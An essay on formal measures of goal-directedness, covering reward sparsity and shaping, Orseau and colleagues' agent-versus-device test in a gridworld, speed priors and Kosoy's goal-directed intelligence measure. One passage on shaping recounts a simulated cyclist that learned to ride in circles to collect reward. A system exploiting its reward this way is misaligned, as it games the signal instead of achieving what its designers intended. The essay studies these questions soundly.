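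Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead of weights, so this result does not refute theirs, but it suggests that a classifier that works on variants of one model may fail on a different model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they did not test this.

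### One entry for a whole history

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a substitute for simplicity because they consider a few rewards easier to specify than many. This is reasonable when the rewards are assigned to a short list of states, but it fails when they are assigned to histories.

A system that starts in L and makes ten moves in the three-cell world can produce 5,741 possible sequences. The reward described earlier gives 1 to the sequence the system produces and 0 to the other 5,740, which makes that sequence strictly optimal. This reward has only one nonzero entry, so no reward that distinguishes between sequences could be sparser.

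The goal of ending up in R looks worse by the same standard, because 1,681 of the 5,741 sequences end in R, which gives this goal 1,681 nonzero entries as a reward on histories. Yet it takes far less information to describe, since picking one cell out of three takes at most two yes-or-no questions, while picking one sequence out of 5,741 can take 13. When rewards are defined on histories, a preference for sparse rewards therefore favours the contrived explanation over the natural one.

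Xu and Rivera mention in passing that utilities over histories can trivially describe any behaviour. They avoid this case by using rewards on states or single transitions. Sparsity cannot replace this restriction, which therefore has to come first.

### Making a sparse reward dense

The number of nonzero entries can change even when the goal does not. Subtracting 1 in every square from the reward for being in R gives −1 in L, −1 in M and 0 in R. The new reward has twice as many nonzero entries but the same optimal policy, because runs in this world never end. A reward of −1 per step until the system reaches a goal square is another common way to specify a single destination, and it is nonzero almost everywhere.

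Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, changes the entries more thoroughly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that any other added reward may change them unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

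Developers use shaping to guide a system that would otherwise seldom find the reward. Other kinds of guidance than potential shaping can go wrong, as Klassen (2016) shows with an example in slides on the 1999 paper. Researchers in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. With potential shaping, the cyclist would lose the reward it had gained once it returned to where it started, so circling would earn no net reward.

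Shaping can even turn an ordinary goal into a policy-copying reward. Start with a reward of 1 in R and let Φ be the highest total available from each cell, which is 8.1 in L, 9 in M and 10 in R. After shaping, moving right from L, moving right from M and staying in R all have a reward of 0. The other four actions have negative rewards:

| Action | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|
| Stay in L | −0.81 |
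| Move left from M | −1.71 |
| Stay in M | −0.9 |
| Move left from R | −0.9 |

This reward has the same form as the one Skalse and colleagues used to prove that every policy is optimal for some reward, except that the penalties differ in size. A sparse reward for reaching R and a reward for copying (right, right, stay) can therefore favour exactly the same behaviour.

That is a serious problem for classifying a goal by one particular reward function, but not for a score that depends only on the policy. The policy (right, right, stay) has the same probability under random rewards whether its developer trained it with the sparse reward or the shaped one. The same is true of the version for near-optimal policies because, as Klassen notes, shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount.

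*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) supports this view of shaping. In *Q-learning*, a system estimates the total reward that will follow each action and revises its estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and adding Φ to the initial estimates. A learner given shaping rewards and a learner given the adjusted estimates behave identically if they have the same experiences and choose actions by comparing estimates. Shaping therefore changes the learner's initial estimates without changing what it is learning to achieve.

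The objection does apply to conclusions about a system's goals that rest on how it was trained. Xu and Rivera speculate that developers might use a dense reward signal to build a capable system that is not goal-directed. Density alone cannot guarantee this, because shaping can add a reward at every step and still lead to the same policy as a reward at the destination. If dense training does make systems less goal-directed, the cause must be what the signal rewards or how the system learns from it.

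### Goals that are naturally dense

Some goals naturally have dense rewards. A heating controller that tries to keep a room at 20°C may do better the closer the temperature is to 20. Its reward could be minus the distance from 20, which is nonzero at every other temperature. If the controller can always reach and hold 20, a reward of 1 at exactly 20 leads to the same policy, so a measure that favours sparse rewards can still count the controller as goal-directed.

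The two rewards favour different choices when every option involves some error. Suppose the controller can either hold the room at 19 or use a faulty heater that gives 20 half the time and 10 the other half. The sparse reward favours the faulty heater, while the dense one favours a steady 19, which has an average error of 1 degree instead of 5. If the controller chooses the steady 19 here, but chooses 20 over 19 when it can have either for certain, no reward that is nonzero at only one temperature makes both choices strictly best. Each further choice between imperfect options can require another nonzero entry, although the rule "as close to 20 as possible" stays just as short.

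Xu and Rivera suggest that some notion of compressibility could replace sparsity. They compare their measure with one by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which penalises the complexity of the utility function instead of counting its nonzero entries.

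## What does comparison with a mechanical explanation add?

The safeguards described so far restrict the candidate goals or give some of them less weight. Another approach is to replace random action with a baseline that is harder to beat, such as the device that moves right unless a wall blocks it. Orseau and colleagues do this by asking whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs. In their terms, an observer treats the system as a *device* when explaining its behaviour with a rule and as an *agent* when explaining it with a goal.

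Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the comparison between explaining behavior by a goal and explaining it mechanically. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the board. But the network's mechanical description is a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

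### The two mixtures

The experiments use a gridworld with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter moves a triangle around the grid, and the observer must judge from these moves whether the triangle is better described as a device or an agent.

A device reacts to its last move and to the cell ahead of it in that direction. There are four moves, and the cell can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A table with one move for each context defines a deterministic device, and there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables. To allow for errors, Orseau and colleagues give each context its own probabilities for the four moves and average over all possible sets of probabilities with equal weight.

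This average, or *mixture*, adjusts to what the system does. If a context has come up n times and a certain move followed it k times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time the context comes up. The first move in any context therefore gets 1/4. If the system keeps repeating it, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

An agent pursues one of the four balloons. The observer works out the best moves towards each balloon from every position, assuming a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere. The agent makes errors at an unknown rate and otherwise takes a best move, and the mixture averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. If each step has only one best move, T correct moves in a row towards a given balloon have a probability of 1/(T + 1). Each balloon has a weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives this run a probability of at least 1/(4(T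 + 1)).

Orseau and colleagues then give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of 1/2 each. If the agent mixture gives the observed moves probability A and the device mixture gives them probability D, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | moves) = A/(A + D).

### How averaging penalises flexibility

Even with so many tables available, the device mixture does not always predict best, because its weight is divided among them. In the three-cell world, suppose the devices are the 12 deterministic policies, the goals are being in L, in M and in R, and neither devices nor agents make mistakes. If the system follows (right, right, stay), one device predicts this perfectly, but it has only 1/12 of the weight. The goal of being in R also predicts it perfectly and has 1/3 of the weight, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a goal. For the shuttle, (right, left, left), the device mixture again gives the policy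 a probability of 1/12, while the goals give it 0.

This calculation has no separate penalty for complexity. As *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains, a model that can generate many datasets cannot give a high probability to all of them, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The preference for simple explanations here follows from the arithmetic, although people often defend such a preference on aesthetic grounds, as MacKay (2003) notes in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*.

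Averaging also limits the damage from policy-copying rewards. If the 12 copying rewards replace the three goals, each policy gets 1/12 from both mixtures, so the odds are even. If all 15 candidates are included with equal weight, the three policies that go to one cell and stay there get 2/15, and the other nine get 1/15. The odds in favour of a goal are then 1.6 to 1 for those three and 0.8 to 1 for the rest.

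The penalty for flexibility applies only once. If the observer watches the system act in all three cells again and it repeats its moves, both explanations predict those moves perfectly and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Only situations that are new to the device mixture can provide further evidence for a goal.

*It's all in your head* (2026) raises the question of whether to add a manual complexity penalty to this automatic one. Orseau and colleagues use no manual penalty in the gridworld, where the four balloons have equal weights, but add one in their general version.

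### Results in the gridworld

For each run, the table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the moves. A lower number means a better prediction, and the difference between the two numbers determines the odds.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
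| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Changes goal, if agents have one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Changes goal, if agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
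| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the wall-follower, Orseau and colleagues also report a log posterior that implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. This doesn't match their likelihoods, but it supports the same conclusion.

The device's score for circling is easy to approximate. A system going round a small square on an open floor encounters only four contexts, and the formula gives about 18.1 nats over 25 steps. About 5.5 nats come from the first move in each context, when the mixture has no earlier moves in that context to predict from.

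On the roundabout route, the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. Random guessing would give a log loss of 91.5 nats over a run of that length. The device mixture reduces this loss by only 8 nats, while the agent mixture reduces it by more than 19, despite the detours. A goal can therefore explain the moves better than a mechanical account even when the system pursues it badly, provided that no simple rule explains them well either.

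In the run with a change of goal, the system set off towards one balloon but, before reaching it, turned towards the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal would have had to make many errors to follow this path. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A change at step 20 adds a penalty of about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats, which is small compared with the 62 nats that the new model saves. The evidence for the green balloon became conclusive only once the system had entered the middle corridor.

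Allowing the agent to change goals turns odds of a trillion to one for a device into odds of 700 trillion to one for an agent. This is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but the devices had no matching option to switch from one table to another halfway through. The penalty for switching goals is also essential, because without it almost any step would count as a step towards some balloon.

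Neither explanation works for the random run, because uniform guessing has a log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than that of either mixture. The odds of 12 to 1 arise only because the two mixtures have to share all the probability. If uniform guessing were a third hypothesis with the same prior, its posterior probability would be about 95%.

### What the rival adds and what the list of goals adds

The circling system also shows how much the result depends on the list of four balloons. Random guessing would score 34.7 nats over the system's 25 steps, and the agent mixture scores 37.48, which is worse than chance. The four goals would therefore have failed to explain circling even if the comparison had included no devices.

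The choice of alternative explanation matters more when a system happens to move towards a balloon for mechanical reasons. Suppose a ball rolls ten cells down a corridor towards the magenta balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/44, which is about 24,000 times its probability under random moves (1/4¹⁰) but only 6.5 times its probability under the device mixture (1/286).

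Even 6.5 to 1 is too high for a rolling ball. The odds are this high because the two mixtures treat errors differently. The device mixture learns separate probabilities for all four moves in each context, whereas an agent has a single error rate. If each device were a fixed table with a single error rate, the device mixture would also give the ball 1/44, and the odds would be even. The published odds therefore depend partly on how the device mixture models errors, which has nothing to do with goals.

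The result also depends on the choice of sensors. The devices see only one cell ahead, while the agents plan with a map of the whole grid. A device that could smell the magenta balloon could take a fairly direct route to it using only the rule "go where the smell is strongest". Orseau and colleagues chose both the goals and the rules, so classifying something as an "agent" means only that one of their four goals explained its behavior better than the rules they allowed.

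They mention that the wall-follower can seem to "want to avoid walls" until one sees the simple rule behind its behaviour. But their list of goals included none about walls, so the experiment did not test this explanation. Suppose we add a fifth goal, "keep beside a wall", and the run lasts 30 steps. The system can stay beside a straight wall by going on, turning back or pushing against the wall, so three of the four moves tie for best. The goal therefore predicts each move only slightly better than chance, and describing the whole run takes about 30 ln 3 + ln 31 + ln 5 = 38 nats. The device explanation is still much shorter, at 20.09 nats.

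A more specific goal would reverse this result. If the fifth goal is to go round the room anticlockwise beside the wall, and each step has one best move, the run takes only ln 31 + ln 5 = 5 nats to encode. The data then favour the goal over the device by about 3 million to 1. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem of granularity when they ask how to distinguish a system with one goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a system with a more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. In the gridworld, the two versions make different predictions, so the data can favour one of them, but only if the observer has included both in the list of goals.

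To include the anticlockwise goal in their list, Orseau and colleagues would have had to change the state, which in their experiments is the system's position. The circuit fails the ranking test on positions because each cell would have to rank above the cell two places before it, which is impossible on a closed loop. So the restriction to rewards on positions and the choice of four balloons together prevent the wall-follower from counting as an agent, which the comparison with devices could not do alone.

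An observer who allowed the anticlockwise circuit would also have to allow other routines of the same kind, and each addition would reduce the weight of the rest. But the circuit would stay ahead of the device until the observer allowed about 17 million equally weighted routines.

### All computable devices and goals

Orseau and colleagues propose a general version that includes every device and every reward a computer program can describe, which avoids choosing the candidates by hand. A device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. Rewards get weights in the same way. This weighting follows Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. If some program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, no matter how long the run is.

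This version limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. One can turn any agent into a device by writing a program that contains a planner, a model of the environment and the agent's goal. The planner and the model form an *interpreter*, which is the same for every goal. If the interpreter takes c bits, an agent with a 20-bit goal becomes a device of at most about 20 + c bits. The device mixture therefore gives any behaviour at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the agent mixture gives it, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1. The value of c depends on the programming language.

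The goal-based description has this advantage only because the planner's length isn't counted. For AlphaGo's network, the competing device descriptions include both the long list of numbers and a short program that works through every possible game and picks a winning move. That program would take absurdly long to run, but Solomonoff's weights depend only on length.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* takes running time into account. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analyse it and a variant of their own in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. In the variant, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, which corresponds to ℓ + log₂ t bits. A planner that examines 2²⁰⁰ possible futures runs for at least 2²⁰⁰ steps, which adds at least 200 bits. Counting time therefore raises the number of bits needed to describe a far-sighted agent as a device, as it should.

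The penalty for running time creates the opposite problem, however, because this scheme applies it to devices but not to agents. Working out the best policy for a reward can take a great deal of computation, but none of it counts against the agent explanation. Suppose a device has a 100-bit program and runs for 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. The time penalty adds 20 bits, for a total of 120. A reward for copying this device might take 110 bits to describe, 10 more than the device's program, with no time penalty. The agent explanation is therefore favoured by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. As Orseau and colleagues recognise, everything may then look like an agent.

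### The doubled penalty on goals

As a remedy, they suggest, "for example", giving a reward of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The copying reward then comes to 220 bits, compared with 120 for the device, so the device is the preferred explanation. They say this compensates for the excessive penalty on devices, but that does not explain why the factor should be two rather than one and a half or three.

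Doubling the penalty on goals can also make a system with a complicated goal count as a device. Suppose the goal takes 100 bits to describe, and the best device that fits the system's behaviour has a penalty of 150 bits. The system counts as an agent under the ordinary penalty, but as a device under the doubled one, because the goal's penalty rises to 200 bits. Very slow devices still count as agents, because a 100-bit device that runs for more than 2¹²⁰ steps has a larger penalty than its copying reward, even after the doubling.

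Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's original prior can be rewritten, up to a constant factor, so that a program of length ℓ and running time t has a weight of 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Length counts twice because Schmidhuber defined the prior using a procedure that runs programs in phases, each with half the weight of the one before. A longer program finishes in a later phase, and it also gets a smaller share of the weight within each phase. This might seem to give an independent reason to count the length of a goal twice, since the length of a device already counts twice.

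But the doubled penalty then no longer solves the problem, as the costs in bits show.

| Description | Filan and colleagues' variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Device of 100 bits, running for 2²⁰ steps | 120 | 220 |
| Copying reward of 110 bits, ordinary penalty | 110 | 110 |
| Copying reward of 110 bits, doubled penalty | 220 | 220 |

With Schmidhuber's prior, the device ties with the copying reward, and any device that runs longer loses to it. With the variant, the doubled penalty excludes the copying reward, but equal treatment no longer justifies the penalty. Orseau and colleagues cite both papers without saying which version they mean, but neither version both justifies the doubled penalty and makes it exclude the copying reward.

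A better-motivated remedy would penalize a reward for the time it takes to compute. A copying reward generally has to run the device to check whether an action matches the device's, so it would be penalized for the same million steps. In the variant, its total would be 130 bits and the device's would be 120, and this 10-bit gap would stay the same however slow the device was. Planning time would still not be penalized, so a simple goal that is hard to achieve would keep its advantage. For example, a program that spends a week finding the factors of a large number would count as an agent, because multiplying the factors to check the answer takes very little time. It seems fair to say that such a program is trying to factor the number.

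Leaving the planner out when measuring the complexity of a goal-based explanation still needs a justification. Orseau and colleagues mention the possibility of a prior that reflects the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge. People may already have something like a planner in their heads, which they use to predict one another, so attributing a goal takes them little extra effort. That is a good reason not to count the planner, but it makes the result depend on the observer.

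### Are agents and devices competing hypotheses?

McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment, and they present this no-go theorem as a challenge for this kind of test. A Bayesian can reply that the test requires only that some behaviours be more probable under one mixture than under the other, even if a device could produce all of them. In the three-cell example with 15 candidates, every policy was strictly optimal for some reward on the list, yet the odds still differed by a factor of two.

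McGregor and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues score each move using only the moves before it. Under their method, a contrived goal that the observer could have identified only afterwards shares its prior weight with all the similar goals that turned out to be wrong.

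This reply depends on the prior, because the odds would stay even if the list contained only copying rewards. A Bayesian therefore needs a reason from outside Bayes' rule to give contrived goals little weight.

McGregor and colleagues also object that a mechanical description and a description by goals and beliefs are two explanations of the same system, not competing hypotheses about it. A robot that heads for the magenta balloon is also a machine that turns inputs into outputs, so both descriptions can be true. A 92% probability that the random system is a device therefore makes little sense if taken literally.

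Orseau and colleagues can accept this, because they say every physical system can be described either way and their probability measures how much sense each description makes to an observer. The log-likelihoods can be compared even if both descriptions apply. For the run to the magenta balloon, the goal predicts the moves 6.85 nats better than the rules do, even if the robot's program consists entirely of rules.

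## Can a complexity penalty exclude rewards that copy the policy?

A policy-copying reward has to contain the policy, so its description is usually long. If an observer scores each reward by the amount of behaviour it predicts minus the length of its description, most copying rewards show no net gain.

Suppose a system walks 40 steps through a maze of 256 cells to reach a goal cell. At each step it has four possible moves, only one of which is best. An observer who expects random moves needs 2 bits to record each one, or 80 bits for the run. Naming the goal cell takes 8 bits, and the observer can then work out all 40 moves. Naming the goal therefore saves 80 − 8 = 72 bits.

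If the 40 moves follow no pattern, a copying reward fits them just as well, but it has to list every move. The list takes about 80 bits and predicts 80 bits of behaviour, so the reward saves no bits.

These figures use random action as the baseline and leave out the bits needed to describe the map of the maze and the method of planning. They also hold only if the system makes no mistakes. If five of its moves are wrong, the observer must also record the number of errors (5.4 bits), the steps where they happened (19.3 bits) and the wrong move made each time (7.9 bits). The saving then falls to about 39 bits.

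Breaking the copying reward into a list of small goals saves bits only if the goals are more than four moves apart on average, because naming each goal cell takes 8 bits, as many as recording four moves. Cleverer encodings also fail for most behaviour. There are 2⁸⁰ sequences of 40 moves, but fewer than 2⁶⁰ descriptions shorter than 60 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a million has any reward that saves more than 20 bits. This is a reason to penalise length without having to judge which rewards look contrived.

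The penalty fails when the behaviour is regular but purposeless. If a system alternates between left and right for 40 steps, the random baseline also needs 80 bits to describe its behaviour, but a program for it might take only 15 bits. The reward that copies this policy is about as short as the program, so it saves about 65 bits, almost as much as the goal in the maze. To exclude this reward, the observer needs a baseline that can also use the pattern to shorten its description.

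### The shortest program as the rival

The strictest baseline of this kind is the shortest program that produces the policy π. Its length in bits, in a fixed programming language, is the policy's *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(π). With this baseline, describing the alternating routine by its copying reward saves no bits, because that reward is no shorter than the routine.

Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in 2020 that this baseline also removes almost all the credit for real goals. The reason is the one that limited the odds in the general test by Orseau and colleagues: a planner combined with a goal is itself a program for the policy. If U is the utility function and ζ the beliefs, then

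K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of a general planning program. A goal can therefore never save more than c bits, however much behaviour it predicts.

The table compares the two baselines, with the map still free and a planner that takes 50 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Behaviour | Length of the reward | Saving over random moves | Saving over the shortest program |
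|---|---|---|---|
| 40 best moves towards a goal | 8 | 72 | 50 |
| Left and right in turn, 40 moves | 15 | 65 | 0 |
| 40 moves without a pattern | 80 | 0 | 0 |

If the observer watches the system reach the same numbered cell in 20 different mazes, the saving over random moves rises to 1,592 bits, but the saving over the shortest program stays at 50 bits because the same planner produces all 20 runs.

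A programming language with a built-in planner would reduce even a 50-bit saving to almost nothing. Kosoy therefore wanted a definition under which the saving could grow without limit, so that the choice of language would stop mattering.

### Counting computation as well as length

Her first fix, like the speed prior, counts the computation needed to run a program as well as the program's length. Finding the best action can then count as far more complex than checking whether an outcome is good.

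To measure this cost, Kosoy represents a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states, which reads observations and produces actions. A circuit computes each step of the machine, and a program writes out the circuit. The complexity C combines five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which is the time each step takes
- the memory that the circuit and the machine's states require
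- the time the program takes to write out the circuit
- the memory the program needs while doing so

The last two quantities correspond roughly to the resources needed to train a system, and the second and third to the resources needed to use it. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities counts about as much as storing an n-bit answer. Each quantity has a weight, with the weight of program length fixed at 1.

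Suppose, for example, that a lock opens for only one 300-bit code, a 100-bit program can quickly check any code, and the only way to find the right one is to try them all. A reward for opening the lock then takes about 100 bits to describe. A program that tries every code needs the checker and a search loop of perhaps 50 bits. If only program length counts, the policy of entering the right code therefore takes at most 150 bits to describe, and describing the goal instead saves at most 50.

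However, the search takes up to 2³⁰⁰ steps. If each doubling of the running time adds 1 bit to the penalty, the penalty for searching is about 450 bits. Storing the code has a lower penalty, 300 bits. The goal then saves about 200 bits. Because the measure depends only on behaviour, a system that has memorised the code gets the same score as one that found it by searching.

The saving depends on the penalty for running time, which Kosoy leaves open. If each doubling of running time adds a quarter of a bit, the search counts as 225 bits and the goal saves 125. The saving reaches 200 bits when the penalty is half a bit per doubling. Above that it stops growing, because storing the code takes fewer bits than searching for it.

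### Beliefs that no program can compute

Kosoy first thought that a definition without computation costs would be empty, but later wrote that this was wrong. Her second repair uses Solomonoff's prior, which weights environments by program length, as the general test by Orseau and colleagues weights devices. The resulting mixture of environments is not computable, although each environment in it is. The short phrase "the optimal policy for this utility function and Solomonoff's prior" is therefore not a program, so the inequality that limited the saving to c bits no longer applies.

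The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that maximises expected reward under Solomonoff's prior. No program reproduces AIXI's behaviour exactly, so that behaviour has infinite Kolmogorov complexity even when AIXI's goal is simple.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Both repairs lead to the same formula for what Kosoy calls *goal-directed intelligence*, or g. A policy's score is the largest value, over all utility functions U and beliefs ζ, of

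[smallest C(π′)] − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ),

where π′ ranges over the policies that do at least as well as π by the standards of U and ζ.

The first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves as much as π. Using the simplest one prevents a policy from scoring high just because it is needlessly complicated. The second term is the complexity of the goal. The third is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far the beliefs ζ depart from a reference prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. In the version that ignores computation, K replaces C and ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior.

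If no program does as well as π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy must be optimal, because some program could approximate any better policy closely enough to do as well as π.

For a copying reward, C(U) is about equal to C(π). The first term is at most C(π), because π is itself one of the policies that do as well as π. The difference is therefore about zero or less, whether the policy is a patternless list or a simple routine. If a copying reward also fits a system with an ordinary goal, it doesn't lower the system's score, because g uses the explanation that gives the highest value.

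Kosoy says that copying the policy into the beliefs does not help either, but the formula does not seem to guarantee this. The divergence is large when ζ gives very little weight to environments that ζ₀ weights heavily, but it does not grow with the complexity of an environment that ζ adds. For example, if ζ gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world where any departure from π leads to disaster, the divergence is at most 1 bit, however complicated π is. If the utility function is patient enough and mostly concerns that world, much of the complexity of π could then count towards g.

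### A commenter's doubt

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal raised the copying reward as an objection. A short piece of code, a *wrapper*, turns any deterministic policy into a reward that copies it, so the reward is only slightly more complex than the policy. The commenter asked whether this small difference in complexity was supposed to separate goal-directed policies from the rest.

Kosoy replied that the copying reward fails because the overhead is small. A high score requires a reward much simpler than the policy, so the overhead "should be substantially negative".

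The commenter was not convinced, because a wrapper can also turn a copying reward back into the policy by trying each available action and checking which one earns the reward. Any way of shortening the reward would therefore shorten the policy too, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed that this is true of copying rewards but said it need not be true of others.

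In the lock example, a program that tries each possible next digit gets no information from the reward until the whole code is entered. It therefore has to search for the code, because it cannot work out the policy from the reward one action at a time.

The commenter's inequality would still hold for every reward if the penalty counted only program length and a program could compute the beliefs. A general planner would then serve as the wrapper, recovering the policy from any goal with a fixed number of extra bits. So Kosoy's reply is correct only because of her two repairs.

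### Optimization power

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially the *optimization power* that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate it, an observer needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure of how common each outcome would be without optimisation. If a fraction p of outcomes are at least as good as the one the system achieved, its optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits.

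A system that reaches the best of 256 cells has a power of 8 bits if the observer treats every cell as equally likely. If the observer compares the system with 40 random moves instead, only one sequence in 2⁸⁰ reaches that cell, so the power is 80 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes the choice of baseline explicit by including a default distribution over outcomes in its general set-up.

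Optimization power can be turned into g by treating policies as the outcomes and giving each policy π′ a weight of 2^(−C(π′)). If the simplest policy that does at least as well as π has most of the weight of all such policies, then log₂(1/p) is about equal to the complexity of that policy. Kosoy then subtracts the complexity of the goal and the beliefs.

That subtraction deals with a problem Yudkowsky also discusses. If 30 coin flips come up in some random-looking order, an observer can suppose that a mind wanted exactly that order. The coin would then have 30 bits of optimization power, but stating the preference would also take 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, shorten the whole description of events.

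He adds that there should be no better description that leaves out goals. A coin that always lands heads passes the first test, since "it wants heads" is much shorter than a long list of flips. It fails the second, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. The two tests correspond to the two baselines in the table, random action and the shortest program. Yudkowsky expects goal-based descriptions to pass the second test when an observer can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict where it will end up, even after a disturbance.

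A commenter on the 2008 essay objected to counting all outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. Suppose any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The same objection applies to g, which compares a policy with everything that does at least as well. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing how probable the observed moves are under each hypothesis.

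### The 2023 definition

The definition that Xu and Rivera cite as Kosoy (2023) comes from a survey of her research programme, *The learning-theoretic agenda: Status 2023*. Kosoy calls the measure the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*, or ADAM, and offers it as tentative:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum again covers policies that do at least as well as π. The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no single choice attains it.

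Here U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, and it may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. M is a universal machine, which can run any program. The beliefs are the version of Solomonoff's prior that M generates. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both U and M.

This formula replaces the divergence with the complexity of M, which fixes the flaw in the earlier formula. A machine that gave half its weight to a world built around π would have to contain π, so its description would be about as long as π's.

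Under this definition, AIXI has an infinite score. A computable policy π scores at most about K(π), because π is one of the policies that do as well as π. Kosoy therefore suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the language used to measure complexity changes g by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

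Computable policies can also have arbitrarily high scores. For some goals, no program matches AIXI. Given such a goal and any number n, the best policy with a program shorter than n bits falls short of AIXI by some margin, because there are only finitely many such policies. Other computable policies come closer. The simplest of these has a complexity of at least n, and no policy that does as well is simpler. Its score is therefore at least its own complexity minus the fixed penalty for the goal and the machine.

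Such policies are quite unlike ordinary AI systems. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that a program that explicitly searches for the best action is usually short, even if it searches an enormous number of possibilities. The Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that A(4, 4) has far more digits than the universe has atoms. Telling a planner to examine that many possibilities takes only a few extra bits. The planner may therefore pursue a goal extremely well and still have a low score.

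Kosoy accepted the point and said this was why she expected the version without computation costs to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would use a measure like C. The second repair therefore makes g well defined, but using g in practice depends on the first repair.

### What g can say about a gridworld

Gridworlds are a hard case even for the version that penalizes computation, because planning in them takes so little of it. To find the best route through 256 cells with four moves each, a program has to check about 1,000 moves. At 1 bit per doubling, this adds 10 bits to the planner's 50, so if the map adds no bits, the goal can save at most about 60. In a maze with a million cells, about 4,000 times as many, the search checks about 4 million moves and adds 22 bits, which raises the limit by only 12 bits.

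*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the general reason. A program can find the best policy for an MDP in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the logarithm of that number grows slowly. But Kosoy's agenda notes that when the system cannot see the whole state, finding even an approximately optimal policy can be very hard, although simulating the environment is easy. This kind of difference between the difficulty of planning and the difficulty of simulation raises g.

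Kosoy's definitions also count the map's complexity, because an accurate map is part of the system's beliefs. Consider a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, and a policy that heads for a goal from every cell and stays there. The policy's moves use every open passage once, so an observer can reconstruct the maze from them and identify the goal as the cell where they all end. The policy therefore contains the same information as the map and the goal together, and explaining it by that goal and an accurate map shortens its description by at most a constant.

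A system that can solve any maze it sees doesn't need a particular map in its prior beliefs. But a short planner can also do this, so the limit returns to about the planner's complexity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued similarly that playing checkers seems to need no more optimization power than water needs to run downhill, since a program can now play it provably correctly. Others objected that solving a problem can still take optimization even when the method is known.

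The saving over random action is easier to use in small environments, although regular routines also raise it. A low g is weak evidence that a gridworld policy lacks a goal, because even the best possible maze-solver would score low.

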